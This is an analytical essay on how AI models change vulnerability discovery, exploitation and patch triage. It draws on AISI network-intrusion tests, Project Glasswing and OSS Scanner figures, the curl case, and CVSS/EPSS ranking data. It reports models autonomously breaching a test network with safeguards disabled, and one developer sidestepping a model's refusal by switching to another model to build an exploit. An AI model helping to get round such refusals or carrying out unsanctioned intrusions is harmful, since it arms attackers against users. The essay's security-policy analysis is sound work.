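| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

These success rates are averages over different targets, so a 39% rate does not mean an attacker can expect to break into any given hard target after two or three tries. An attacker may succeed every time on some targets and never on others. On the Elite challenges, extra attempts did not improve either model's results.

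#### The Zero Energy test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, has tested whether models can break into a whole network. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI reported that the model finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps.

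AISI then spent five months building a much harder network, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. The network follows many recommended security practices, and its builders did not plant a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into it, without human help, in every run they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details:

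| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. According to Constantin, the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier test networks. A model working this way validates the attack as it goes. It tries something, checks whether it has gained any access, and uses the result to choose what to try next. For $168, an attacker could hire a skilled human tester for a few hours at most.

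The conditions favored the models, however. AISI had switched off the safeguards meant to stop the models from helping with attacks, and a setup error gave them more access at the start than AISI intended. Nobody was defending the network while they worked. AISI said its earlier networks also lacked penalties for triggering alerts. In the earlier formula, d was zero, and any model with some chance of success could keep trying until its time or budget ran out.

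There were also only twelve runs. By the same reasoning as for the 29 test runs, twelve successes allow 95% confidence only that the model succeeds at least 78% of the time under these conditions. That rate would be more than enough for most attackers, but it does not show how often the model would succeed against a network whose defenders respond.

Defenders could make attacks much less likely to succeed by changing the network while an attack is under way. *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense*, a paper from Alias Robotics, reports that attackers' success rate fell to between 0% and 55%, depending on the setup, when the company's automated defender closed connections and changed rules during attacks. Alias Robotics is a vendor describing its own technology, but the result is plausible, because what worked for the attacker a minute ago may no longer work and has to be tested again.

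AISI thought its results supported OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical" for cyber capability. OpenAI defines that level as being able to develop functional zero-day exploits for many hardened, critical real-world systems without human intervention, or to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. A model at that level would itself do much of the testing that brokers' prices used to pay for. The evidence is weakest for avoiding detection.

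### When defenders confirm the flaw

An attacker who starts with unconfirmed candidates has to work out which are real flaws. Defenders often save attackers this work by publishing a fix, because the maintainers have already confirmed the flaw and judged it worth fixing. The changed lines also show roughly where the flaw is.

The attacker still has to build an exploit and find somebody who hasn't installed the patch, but this is a smaller and better-defined task than searching for a zero-day. Riley (2026) reports in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* that Google's analysts think attackers may find it more efficient to use language models on n-days, because the material to examine is limited.

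The AI framework that Google reported in November 2026 tests exploits automatically. Google's analysts found it, under the name exploit_agent, on an attacker's server that had been left exposed to the internet. It compares the code of popular web applications before and after each patch announcement, looks for the flaw, drafts an exploit and runs it. Markovic writes that this was the first time Google had seen attackers automate the whole process with no human involved. In September, Google had still found no fully autonomous attacks in use.

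The server also held data stolen from victims, but it is unclear how much of it exploit_agent had obtained. The attacker seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. The same server contained scripts for guessing passwords and for planting tools that give an attacker continuing access to a website. A comment in the configuration file described the project as a pilot. Google's finding shows that an attacker had automated the check, but not how often the exploits passed it.

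In late August 2026, at least one group of attackers was already exploiting two flaws in PaperCut, a program that manages office printers, as zero-days. That group had made the combined attack work before the flaws were disclosed, and the disclosure allowed others to catch up within days. According to Riley, security researchers used language models to produce working exploits within a day of the disclosure. Four days after the disclosure, the monitoring company GreyNoise was tracking a campaign that had probably also built its exploits with language models and that went on to hit hundreds of organizations. In one of them, the attackers gained control of the whole Windows network within minutes.

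Attackers sometimes exploit a flaw that a defender's AI model found first. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) describes CVE-2026-1731, a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software that let an outsider run commands on the system without logging in. An AI research agent called Hacktron discovered it. Google saw one group of attackers exploiting the flaw within four days of its public disclosure, and another five groups within seven days. They stole data and installed malware, including cryptocurrency miners.

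This account gives no sign that the attackers used AI, and they may not have needed it, since it is easy to test whether a command runs. Somebody else had already found and confirmed the serious flaw, so the attackers didn't have to. Many organizations also take much longer than four days to update.

A patch can also lead attackers to flaws that nobody has fixed. The lead developer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, writes on daniel.haxx.se that when the project announces new vulnerabilities, an "army of AI-using researchers" immediately has models look for similar mistakes elsewhere in the code or for gaps in the fixes. These researchers report what they find, but an attacker could run the same search and keep any zero-days secret.

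Defenders don't always have to give attackers this help. Markovic notes that cloud providers often fix AI-discovered flaws on their own servers without requesting a CVE. Outsiders then have no announcement to learn from, and usually no unpatched copies to attack. Makers of software that customers install themselves can't fix flaws without telling anyone, because customers have to know there is an update to install.

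#### When a rumor is enough

Attackers may not need the finished patch. In August 2026, Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, proposed a fix for a flaw in one of its web libraries. According to the security newsletter tl;dr sec, it was a path traversal flaw in cohttp. Such a flaw can let a visitor read files outside the folder a website is meant to share.

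Madhavapeddy posted the fix publicly so that other developers could discuss it. Within about ten minutes, his website began receiving requests that tested for this kind of flaw (Willison, 2026). Discussion of a fix normally takes a few days, and Madhavapeddy considered a release within a week or two reasonable. He concluded that automated systems were monitoring public code repositories for hints of flaws.

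The timing suggests this but doesn't prove it. Path traversal is an old and common mistake, and scanners test websites for it all the time, so some of the requests might have arrived anyway. The requests are also only evidence of attempts, and they don't show whether any succeeded.

Madhavapeddy's second finding matters more for premise 2. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes him as saying that his own AI agents could find the exploit "just by knowing roughly what it was about", so he could have been using it well before the public patch existed. Willison adds that Claude Fable refused the task, so Madhavapeddy switched to DeepSeek V4 Pro. One company's safeguards barely hindered him because another capable model was available.

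A rumor helps by narrowing the search. A model told to look for any flaw in a large library might produce hundreds of candidates, most of them false. If it is told that there is a path traversal flaw in the code that serves files, it has only a few functions to read, and the attacker has good reason to continue the search if the first attempts fail. However, Madhavapeddy already knew the code well and knew that the flaw was real. Attackers acting on vaguer or false rumors would waste more effort, and a single case doesn't show how often they would succeed. If his experience is typical, keeping a patch secret until its release will protect users only if the discussion of it stays secret too.

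Premise 2 is therefore most accurate for attackers who take a flaw that defenders have confirmed and try it on many systems that are slow to update. It is least accurate for an attacker who needs a new exploit to work, unnoticed, against one well-defended target. Checking takes little effort in the first case partly because defenders have already confirmed and announced the flaw, so attackers don't have to validate it from scratch.

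## How defenders confirm and rank what machines report

Attackers can stop checking candidate flaws once one leads to a working exploit, but defenders who want to fix the most dangerous flaw first have to check them all, because the last one might be the worst. This is the best reason to accept premise 3, that defenders must confirm and rank every report. In practice, though, defenders leave many reports unchecked, including some that describe real flaws.

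### What a defender has to find out

*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) lists questions that maintainers have to answer about each flaw an AI model reports. Is there really a mistake in the code? Does it break a security rule, or is it an ordinary bug? Can an outsider reach the faulty code? Has somebody already found the flaw? Does the project promise to protect against this kind of attack?

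The last question might settle the photo example. If the library's documentation tells users to open only trusted photos, the mistake is real, but the project never promised to handle hostile photos safely. Pesoli and colleagues add that maintainers must determine which versions and build settings the flaw affects, judge the side effects of a patch, and inform the projects that depend on theirs.

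For an attacker, a working exploit settles most of these questions at once, and the rest don't matter.

### What mistakes cost

A defender who wrongly rejects a report leaves a real flaw open. Suppose a report has a 5% chance of describing a serious flaw, attackers have a 1% chance of using that flaw, and an attack would cost the library's users $1 million. Rejecting the report unread then costs the users $500 on average (0.05 × 0.01 × $1,000,000). Paying an expert $175 to check it is therefore worthwhile, even though 19 out of 20 such checks will find nothing serious. An attacker who rejected the same report would lose only one opportunity to attack.

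In open-source projects, a volunteer checks the report, but the library's users would lose the $1 million. The volunteer therefore has less reason to check a doubtful report than the users would like.

Wrongly accepting a report wastes the time of people who are hard to replace. Somebody writes and tests an unnecessary patch, somebody else reviews it, and thousands of users may have to install it. The patch can also introduce a flaw. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) describes an AI-written report that recommended replacing curl's correct code with code that contained the vulnerability it warned about. An attacker misled by the same report would have tried an exploit, seen it fail and moved on.

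Defenders can also overrate a real flaw, which delays work on more serious ones. Garrity compared severity ratings for flaws that both Anthropic's model Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them critical or high, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that high. Sorting by Claude's ratings would have placed fewer than one in ten of the flaws below the rest, so the maintainers still had to do most of the ranking themselves.

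#### When a patch does the damage

Even if defenders understand a flaw correctly, fixing it can break the systems they are trying to protect. In November 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) had trouble with its classified internal network for several days. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, blamed a patch to PHP, a common programming language, after which some systems did not restart as expected. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* cites several other sources who gave the same explanation.

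By the evening of the first day, the NSA had closed its headquarters campus to most employees. The agency had mostly returned to normal by that Friday (Matishak, 2026, *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions*). A source told Matishak (2026, *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network*) that classified national security work had continued unimpeded, and that it was still unknown whether AI had helped find the PHP vulnerability. The outage therefore shows that patching can be disruptive, but not that AI discoveries caused this disruption.

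Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the Federal Aviation Administration also had outages at around the same time (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*). The problems appeared to come from routine updates, security patches or other malfunctions, and the US government said it had no sign that they were connected or that attackers had caused them. Microsoft partly blamed a failed server upgrade, which is not necessarily a security patch. The NSA outage is the clearest example of an outage caused by patching, because a senior official publicly attributed it to that.

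The more patches a company installs, the more likely it is that one will cause an outage. Suppose a company installs 200 security patches a year, and one in 500 stops an important system from working. The company then has a 33% chance of at least one such outage that year. If AI tools triple the number of patches and the failure rate stays the same, the chance rises to 70%.

The company could test each patch for longer, but attackers may need only days to build an exploit, as the PaperCut case showed. Attackers don't face the same choice because they aren't responsible for keeping the victim's systems running.

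### What a confirmed finding costs

Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, expect AI to favor attackers in the short term, partly because of a structural difference in cost between offense and defense. The cost model of Pesoli and colleagues makes it possible to see which of the defender's costs AI reduces. They divide the total cost of a bug-finding campaign into five parts:

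total cost = generation + validation + impact + repair + triage

Generation is the cost of running the model and its tools to produce candidates. Validation covers reproducing the candidates and merging duplicates, and impact covers working out what an attacker could do with the confirmed ones. Repair is the cost of preparing patches, tests and explanations. Pesoli and colleagues use "triage" more narrowly than usual, to mean prioritizing, disclosing, reviewing and releasing the fixes for confirmed findings.

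The cost of each confirmed finding, before any impact assessment or repair, is:

cost per confirmed finding = (generation + validation) / (candidates × confirmed share)

Defenders pay to check every candidate, so the cost of each confirmed vulnerability includes the cost of checking candidates that turn out to be false. If each candidate takes h hours to check, an hour costs w dollars, and a share s of the candidates are confirmed, validation adds h × w / s to the cost of each confirmed finding. This amount doesn't depend on the price of running the model. A defender who spent $175 on each check and confirmed one candidate in five would pay $875 per confirmed finding even if generating candidates were free. If only one in ten were confirmed, the cost would double.

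#### The Firefox figures

Pesoli and colleagues apply the formula to Anthropic's search of Firefox. Anthropic's model scanned nearly 6,000 files, and the company submitted 112 reports to Mozilla. Mozilla accepted only 22 as vulnerabilities, 14 of them high-severity. It therefore had to handle about five reports for each vulnerability and eight for each high-severity one.

Those counts are real, but nobody has published what the campaign cost. For illustration, Pesoli and colleagues assume that generation cost $5,000 to $20,000 and that each report took half an hour to two hours to check, at $100 to $250 an hour.

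| | Low assumptions | High assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Validation of 112 reports | $5,600 | $56,000 |
| Both, per accepted vulnerability | $482 | $3,455 |
| Both, per high-severity vulnerability | $757 | $5,429 |

Under the high assumptions, validation costs almost three times as much as generation. The assumed generation cost is plausible, because Anthropic reported spending less than $20,000 on 1,000 runs of a later model, which produced several dozen findings. The run that found a much-publicized flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. Attackers also pay for their unsuccessful runs, so generation costs give them no obvious advantage.

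Pesoli and colleagues don't say what the other 90 Firefox reports described. If many were real bugs that didn't affect security, Mozilla may have been glad to have them, and attributing all the checking time to the 22 vulnerabilities overstates the work each one required. The formula also understates the defender's burden by leaving out the harm from mistakes, such as wrongly rejected reports and outages caused by patches.

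A well-equipped defender can handle many findings. Mozilla reported that Firefox 150 fixed 271 bugs found by Claude Mythos Preview, 180 of them high-severity. In April 2026, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs from all sources. It already had fuzzing infrastructure and had built a system for running tests, merging duplicates and tracking bugs through to release, but few open-source projects have anything similar.

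A company that scans its own code pays for both generating and validating candidates, so it has a reason to limit the number of poor ones. Someone who scans another project's code pays to generate candidates but can leave the maintainers to validate them, often in unpaid hours. Attackers have to check their own candidates, which gives them a stronger reason to avoid tools that produce mostly false ones.

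### Project Glasswing, from candidates to fixes

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to find flaws in important software. It gave selected companies and open-source organizations access to its Mythos model and also scans open-source projects itself. For its own scans, it publishes figures that track the findings from discovery to repair.

Six outside security firms reproduce candidates for Anthropic, rate their severity and write reports on the confirmed ones. Anthropic sends other findings straight to maintainers without this check, including when maintainers ask for them. Anthropic (2026) gave these totals for November 2, 2026:

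| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by the outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by the firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without review | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

The firms had reviewed about 17% of the candidates. Most of the others, more than 25,000, had not been sent to a reviewer or a maintainer. Anthropic had reported fewer than a third of the 6,009 confirmed findings. Some of the unreported findings may be duplicates or withdrawn, but Anthropic says it also lacks the capacity to report many bugs it knows are real. Maintainers had patched about one in eight of the findings they received. That share should rise, because many of the reports were recent and patches take time.

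Anthropic describes human review as "the rate limiting step," but its total of reported findings more than tripled between May 22 and November. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quoted a figure of 1,596 for May 22. Most of the findings reported by November had not gone through human review.

By the earlier formula, an attacker with the same 37,966 candidates would need about 100 attempts on average to find a working exploit if 1% of them were usable. Each attempt might take longer than a defender's check, but the outside firms have already done more than 60 times as many checks and have not yet checked most of the list.

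#### VulnCheck's criticism

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) interprets the figures much less favorably. VulnCheck examined Anthropic's ledger, a public list of the findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. The ledger had 7,349 entries on November 2. Anthropic had marked 1,654 of them as duplicates, 419 as withdrawn and only 217 as fixed. Since early September, the number of candidates had grown by almost 12,000 and the number marked fixed by 15. VulnCheck also traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic, about 0.5% of those published in 2026, and concluded that the results fell well short of what Anthropic claimed at the launch.

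The figure of 217 understates the number of fixes. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) compared it with Anthropic's own total and found that the 217 are among 629 patched findings. Garrity's September article gave the total as 421, so maintainers patched about 208 more in the following two months, not 15. VulnCheck is still right about the direction, because Anthropic's models produced about 57 new candidates for every additional patch in that period.

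Anthropic marks a ledger entry as a duplicate when it describes the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings, so the 1,654 duplicates show that Anthropic had not merged its findings properly. VulnCheck instead took the jump in duplicates as a sign that other people were finding the flaws while Anthropic delayed reporting them. The duplicates are not evidence of this, but by September Garrity had found 18 published entries for flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, which suggests that others sometimes found the flaws first.

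Many of the duplicates had already reached maintainers. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, writes that Anthropic had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who asked to receive everything in bulk. By November, after removing duplicates and some withdrawn findings, Anthropic counted only 3,225 unreviewed reports. If both figures cover the same set of reports, about a third of what maintainers received was redundant or retracted. Sending the reports unverified saved Anthropic's reviewers time but left maintainers to deal with the extra reports.

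VulnCheck doubts Anthropic's figure that 94.2% of reviewed findings were real. The figure may be accurate for the findings that the firms reviewed, but Anthropic prioritizes those that look most serious. It also includes real bugs that somebody had already reported and bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to fix. It therefore doesn't mean that 94% of all 37,966 candidates are vulnerabilities that need a patch.

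In Anthropic's defense, KIberblick points out that the public figures omit anything that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own software. These private fixes could be Glasswing's most valuable result, but outsiders can't count them. They are a good answer to the claim that the project has achieved little, though they don't reduce the backlog for open-source maintainers.

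KIberblick runs a much smaller search and checks every finding before reporting it. It says it has reported 120 findings to 15 projects, and that 80% of them are now fixed. This fits the idea that maintainers act on more of the reports they receive when the sender has already validated them, but the comparison with Anthropic's 12% is not a fair test because a small campaign can choose its projects and follow up on each report.

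### Sending reports without review

By October 2026, Anthropic had over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities and had manually reviewed about 6,000. Because it was short of reviewers, it offered maintainers the option of receiving findings without that review. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) introduced OSS Scanner, a free service that regularly scans open-source projects whose maintainers sign up. It is modeled on OSS-Fuzz but uses language models to look for flaws.

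Anthropic argued that models' reports had become much better. On CyberGym, which tests how well models find vulnerabilities, the share they found had risen from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. Skipping the review also lets maintainers hear about a serious flaw sooner. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* page says the service is meant for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious vulnerabilities.

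KIberblick's *OSS Scanner* (2026) argues that the service solves Anthropic's problem by moving triage to the maintainers, and that it helps the maintainers only if they have time for that work. In the cost model, Anthropic still pays for generation, but the maintainers take over validation.

#### What curl received

The curl project signed up at the end of October. It already knew that Anthropic's findings could shrink when its maintainers examined them. In May, it had received five findings from the Mythos model, which turned out to be one vulnerability, one ordinary bug and three false alarms. On November 5, OSS Scanner sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities at once, along with 23 ordinary bugs. Stenberg, curl's lead developer, published the maintainers' verdicts on the 45 less than two weeks later:

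| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The scanner correctly reported a problem in the code in 41 of the 45 cases (91%), close to the 94% of reviewed findings that the outside firms confirmed. But only 11% of the reports described vulnerabilities by curl's standards. A model can therefore be very good at finding mistakes in code and still leave the maintainers to decide which ones matter for security.

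Curl's standards had recently become stricter, so some of the 36 ordinary bugs might have counted as minor vulnerabilities earlier in the year. Even so, Stenberg thought the reports were of high quality but labeled bugs as vulnerabilities far too readily. The scanner's severity ratings were fairly modest, with one finding rated medium and the other 44 low. The maintainers lowered the medium one to low.

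The maintainers had to examine nine reports for each vulnerability they confirmed, compared with about five for Firefox. Stenberg submitted the reports over several days to avoid overwhelming the team. He complained that the reports were much too long, and although a few of the suggested patches were almost exactly right, people usually had to work out the fix themselves. By November 18, the team had dealt with 30 of the 41 real problems but had not yet analyzed the 23 other bugs.

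Fixing those problems improved curl, but Stenberg noted that AI tools tend to find bugs that no user has ever run into, which often makes those bugs less important. An attacker with the same 45 reports could have ignored the 36 ordinary bugs, and probably the five minor vulnerabilities too.

Since late October, curl has spread the work by accepting low- and medium-severity reports only in public, where anyone can help assess them or propose a fix. Attackers can also read these reports, so the method suits minor flaws much better than serious ones.

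Stenberg says curl may reconsider taking part in OSS Scanner if the findings remain this trivial. Leaving would give the maintainers fewer reports to check, but curl's code is public, so anyone with a capable model can scan it. Stenberg expects that if curl hadn't asked for the scan, somebody else would probably have found and reported the same problems. An attacker who found a serious problem would keep it secret.

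## Which findings defenders can leave unfixed

Attackers never exploit most published vulnerabilities. Recorded Future's *AI Hype vs. Reality* counts 446 that attackers exploited in 2025, when nearly 50,000 new ones were published. That is around 1%, though some of the 446 were probably older flaws. Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* finds evidence of exploitation for about 6% of published vulnerabilities across all years. If defenders knew in advance which flaws attackers would exploit, they could ignore the rest, and premise 4, that defenders must fix everything, would be false.

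Defenders don't know in advance which findings they can safely leave unfixed, so whether they can skip any depends on how well they can guess. Most of the data concern flaws that already have a CVE and usually a patch, where the defender is typically a company deciding which patches to install first. Maintainers with many new reports have less information to guide them, because two of the three common ranking methods don't cover a flaw until it has a CVE.

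### Ranking by severity, probability or past attacks

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10, based on how hard it is to exploit, what access an attacker needs beforehand, and how much damage could follow. It does not estimate how likely attackers are to exploit the flaw. SANS, a security training organization, points out that a flaw rated 9.8 in obscure software can be less dangerous in practice than one rated 6.5 that ransomware gangs are using.

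CVSS also does little to separate the worst flaws from each other. Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, examined 38,368 CVEs published between mid-March and December 2025, and 3,743 of them scored exactly 9.8. A company with time to fix only half of those would have to choose among them on some other basis.

The score can also depend on who assigns it. CVE-2025-68613 had a score of 9.9 a week after publication, but by day 30 the US National Vulnerability Database had rated it 8.8. A company working through the flaws rated 9.8 or higher would have dropped it from the list, but CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, reported in March 2026 that attackers were exploiting it. Severity can also depend on a product's settings. Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux, rated one AI-discovered kernel flaw as low severity for its own products because the attack has prerequisites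 and the default settings give some protection.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw somewhere in the next 30 days. FIRST, an association of security teams, publishes new estimates every day. According to *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025), the model uses the vendor, the flaw's age, online mentions and published exploit code, among other things, but not the harm an attack would do or the protections a particular company has. An EPSS score can rise too late to help, because some of these signals appear only after people start paying attention to the flaw. The score for CVE-2025-68613 rose from 3.5% on day 7 to 63.8% on day 30.

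A high EPSS score doesn't mean a particular company is likely to be a victim. Cyentia found that fewer than 5% of exploited flaws ever reach more than a tenth of organizations.

CISA's catalog of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) lists flaws that attackers have already used. It therefore contains few false alarms, but a flaw appears in it only after someone has been attacked. Of the flaws from 2025 in Martinuz and Ceravolo's data, CISA listed 132 within 210 days of publication, 70 of them in the first week. A company that checks the catalog once a month could be weeks late for most of these. Attackers can be even faster. Recorded Future cites a VulnCheck finding that nearly 29% of the known exploited flaws of 2025 came under attack on or before the day their CVE appeared.

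### Coverage and efficiency

Researchers judge a ranking method by two measures:

coverage = exploited flaws that the defender fixed / all exploited flaws

efficiency = exploited flaws that the defender fixed / all flaws that the defender fixed

A defender who fixes everything has perfect coverage but very low efficiency, because most of the work goes to flaws that attackers aren't using. Fixing only one flaw that attackers are using makes efficiency perfect but leaves nearly all the other exploited flaws open.

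By these measures, severity predicts exploitation only weakly. *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019) analyzed a sample of 6,550 flaws, 276 of which attackers had exploited. Fixing every flaw with a severity rating of 8 or higher would have taken 1,652 fixes, with 49% coverage and 8.2% efficiency. Fixing only those rated 10 would have taken 432 fixes, but coverage would have fallen to 15% and efficiency would have risen only to 9.5%. Efficiency would have risen much more if severity were a good guide to what attackers use.

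Martinuz and Ceravolo provide the most recent measurements. They reconstructed the scores each flaw had 30 days after publication, set aside the flaws that CISA had already listed, and checked which of the others it added in the following 180 days. Among the 38,368 flaws from 2025, there were 40. Suppose a company had all of these flaws in its systems and fixed those with the highest EPSS scores:

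| Share of flaws fixed | Fixes | Later listed by CISA | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 384 | 8 | 20% | 2.1% |
| 5% | 1,919 | 16 | 40% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 3,837 | 20 | 50% | 0.5% |
| 100% | 38,368 | 40 | 100% | 0.1% |

When the company fixes 1% of the list, it makes 48 fixes for each of the eight exploited flaws it covers. Going from 1% to 5% takes 192 fixes for each additional exploited flaw, and going from 5% to 10% takes 480. To cover the last 20 exploited flaws, the company would have to fix the other 34,531 flaws on the list, or about 1,700 for each one that attackers went on to use.

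Ranking by CVSS did worse. Its top 5% included five of the 40 exploited flaws, and would have included only nine even if ties at 9.8 had been broken in the most favorable way. Picking 5% of all 38,368 flaws at random would include two on average. Fixing every flaw on either list would have taken 3,570 fixes and covered 19 of the exploited flaws, about the same as fixing the top 10% by EPSS alone.

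EPSS did not consistently outperform CVSS. CISA later listed 11 of the flaws published in the first quarter of 2026 as exploited. The top 5% by EPSS included three of them, and the top 5% by CVSS included four. With so few cases, and many flaws again tied at 9.8, this is not enough evidence that CVSS had become the better guide. In both periods, more than half of the exploited flaws were in neither top 5%.

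Earlier results for EPSS were much better. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023) reports that version 3 achieved 90.4% coverage and 24.1% efficiency, compared with 33.5% and 6.1% for fixing the same number of flaws by CVSS score. Fixing 7.3% of all CVEs by EPSS score would have covered 82% of exploited flaws, whereas CVSS would have required fixing 58.1% for the same coverage.

The two sets of results probably differ because they come from tests of different abilities. Attackers keep using flaws that have worked before, and Cyentia found that 38% of exploitation attempts target flaws more than ten years old. A model that receives data on past attacks can easily predict that those attacks will continue. Martinuz and Ceravolo removed the flaws already known to be under attack, leaving the harder task of predicting which others would be attacked. If their company had also fixed the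 92 flaws that CISA listed in the first 30 days, its coverage would have risen from 40% to 82%, with about 2,000 fixes in total. Fixing those 92 flaws would be a good use of its time, but the fixes would have come after attacks had begun somewhere.

Their test used version 4 of EPSS. *EPSS V5 Is Here*, from Empirical Security, which builds the model and sells services around it, reports that version 5, released in June 2026, scored 0.633, up from 0.514. The scores are on the company's own measure of ranking quality, where a perfect model would score 1. Version 5 may well prioritize flaws better, but nobody has yet published a comparable test of how it ranks new ones.

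### The bugs that syzbot leaves open

Free software projects can have large backlogs of bugs that nobody has scored. Google's syzbot continuously fuzzes the Linux kernel, emails developers about each bug it finds, and publishes the bug online, often with a program that triggers it. In February 2026, syzbot listed 6,905 fixed Linux bugs and 1,433 open ones. In June 2022, it had 888 open reports. *Auto-invalidating old syzbot reports* (2022) noted that 577 of those were more than a year old, although some described bugs that developers had already fixed.

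Kernel developers leave many of the bugs syzbot reports open on purpose. Tso (2026), a kernel maintainer, writes in *Re: Policy regarding linux-next only changes* that the vast majority of those he sees require an administrator's privileges or a deliberately corrupted disk image, and that he and the people who fund the work aren't trying to prevent such attacks. He says that getting to zero bugs is "not a goal I can get behind," but he would welcome a way to pick out the reports that deserve attention, since he doesn't have time to go through them all himself.

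Handa (2026), another kernel developer, replied that leaving a minor bug unfixed can prevent syzbot from finding serious ones elsewhere. If a fuzzer keeps crashing the kernel in one place, it may never reach the code beyond that point. Open reports can also hide new bugs, because syzbot merges similar-looking crashes into an existing report until somebody closes it.

Attackers can also read syzbot's website, which lists real bugs that the developers have not fixed, with working triggers for many of them. They still have to find the bugs that are more serious than they look.

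#### SyzScope

A fuzzer's report can understate a bug's severity because the sanitizer stops the program at the first illegal memory access. In the photo example, the report would describe only an out-of-bounds read, even if the parser would next use the same false length to write a marker at the end of the caption. That write would let an attacker overwrite other data, which is usually much more dangerous than reading it.

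Zou, Li and colleagues (2021), in *SyzScope*, looked for such hidden effects in Linux. They counted a bug as high-risk if it could let an attacker write to memory improperly, redirect the kernel to code of the attacker's choosing, or make the kernel release the wrong piece of memory. Everything else, including illegal reads, warnings and ordinary crashes, was low-risk. They took 1,170 bugs that syzbot's reports made look low-risk and examined each in three steps:

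1. For up to three hours, a fuzzer varied the program that triggered the bug and let the kernel keep running after the first error, to see what else went wrong.
2. An analysis of the source code, without running it, looked for dangerous operations that the bug might lead to.
3. For up to four hours, a technique called symbolic execution treated the data an attacker could control as unknowns and worked out whether any values would make the kernel perform those operations.

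The researchers fuzzed only bugs that developers had already fixed. This let them check that a new effect came from the same bug by confirming that the fix made the effect disappear.

SyzScope found high-risk effects in 183 of the 1,170 bugs, or 16%. In 173 of these, an attacker could write to memory improperly, and in 42, an attacker might be able to take control of what the kernel runs next. The share with high-risk effects was 18% for fixed bugs and 11% for open ones, probably because the open ones did not go through the fuzzing step.

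A bug's first symptom still helped predict its risk. Of the 287 bugs that began as illegal reads, 48% proved high-risk, compared with 5% of the 883 that began as warnings or other errors. Fixing only the quarter of bugs that began as illegal reads would have covered 75% of the high-risk bugs, with 48% efficiency. That is a much better trade-off than EPSS offers for new flaws, though high risk is easier to predict than exploitation, since a bug can be high-risk without anyone exploiting it.

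For a few of the bugs, Zou and colleagues wrote three programs that took control of what the kernel was running. They did not try to build complete exploits, which would also have to defeat the kernel's defenses. Their results show that "low-risk" often meant that nobody had looked further, though not that attackers could have used all 183 bugs. Developers also act on the label, taking an average of 89 days to start fixing out-of-bounds reads, compared with 29 days for out-of-bounds writes.

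#### CVE-2019-2215

Spyware probably exploited at least one bug that syzbot had reported without any security warning. The bug was a memory error in Binder, a part of Android's kernel, and let a malicious app take full control of a phone. According to Stone (2019), of Google's security research team Project Zero, syzbot reported the bug in November 2017, and developers fixed it in Linux and several versions of the Android kernel in February 2018. But the fix never appeared in one of Android's monthly security bulletins, so many phones already on sale, including Google's Pixel and Pixel 2, did not get it.

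In late summer 2019, Google received information that the company NSO was using an exploit for an unidentified Android flaw to install its Pegasus spyware. Stone compared the kernels of affected and unaffected phones and found that the Binder bug matched every detail. Pixel phones received updates in October, almost two years after syzbot's report. Android explained the delay by saying that neither the report nor the Linux patch had mentioned security implications.

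Developers fixed the bug in 2018, but nobody had worked out what an attacker could do with it, so nobody knew that getting the fix onto people's phones was urgent. A better ranking of published vulnerabilities would not have helped, because the bug had no CVE until 2019. Neither EPSS nor CISA's catalog existed in 2018, but both would miss a similar bug today if it had no CVE. The same thing could happen again. In February 2026, syzbot also listed 223 fixes that were missing from older kernel versions.

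One case cannot show how common this is. Attackers have not been seen using the great majority of syzbot's bugs, and Tso may be right about most of those he leaves open.

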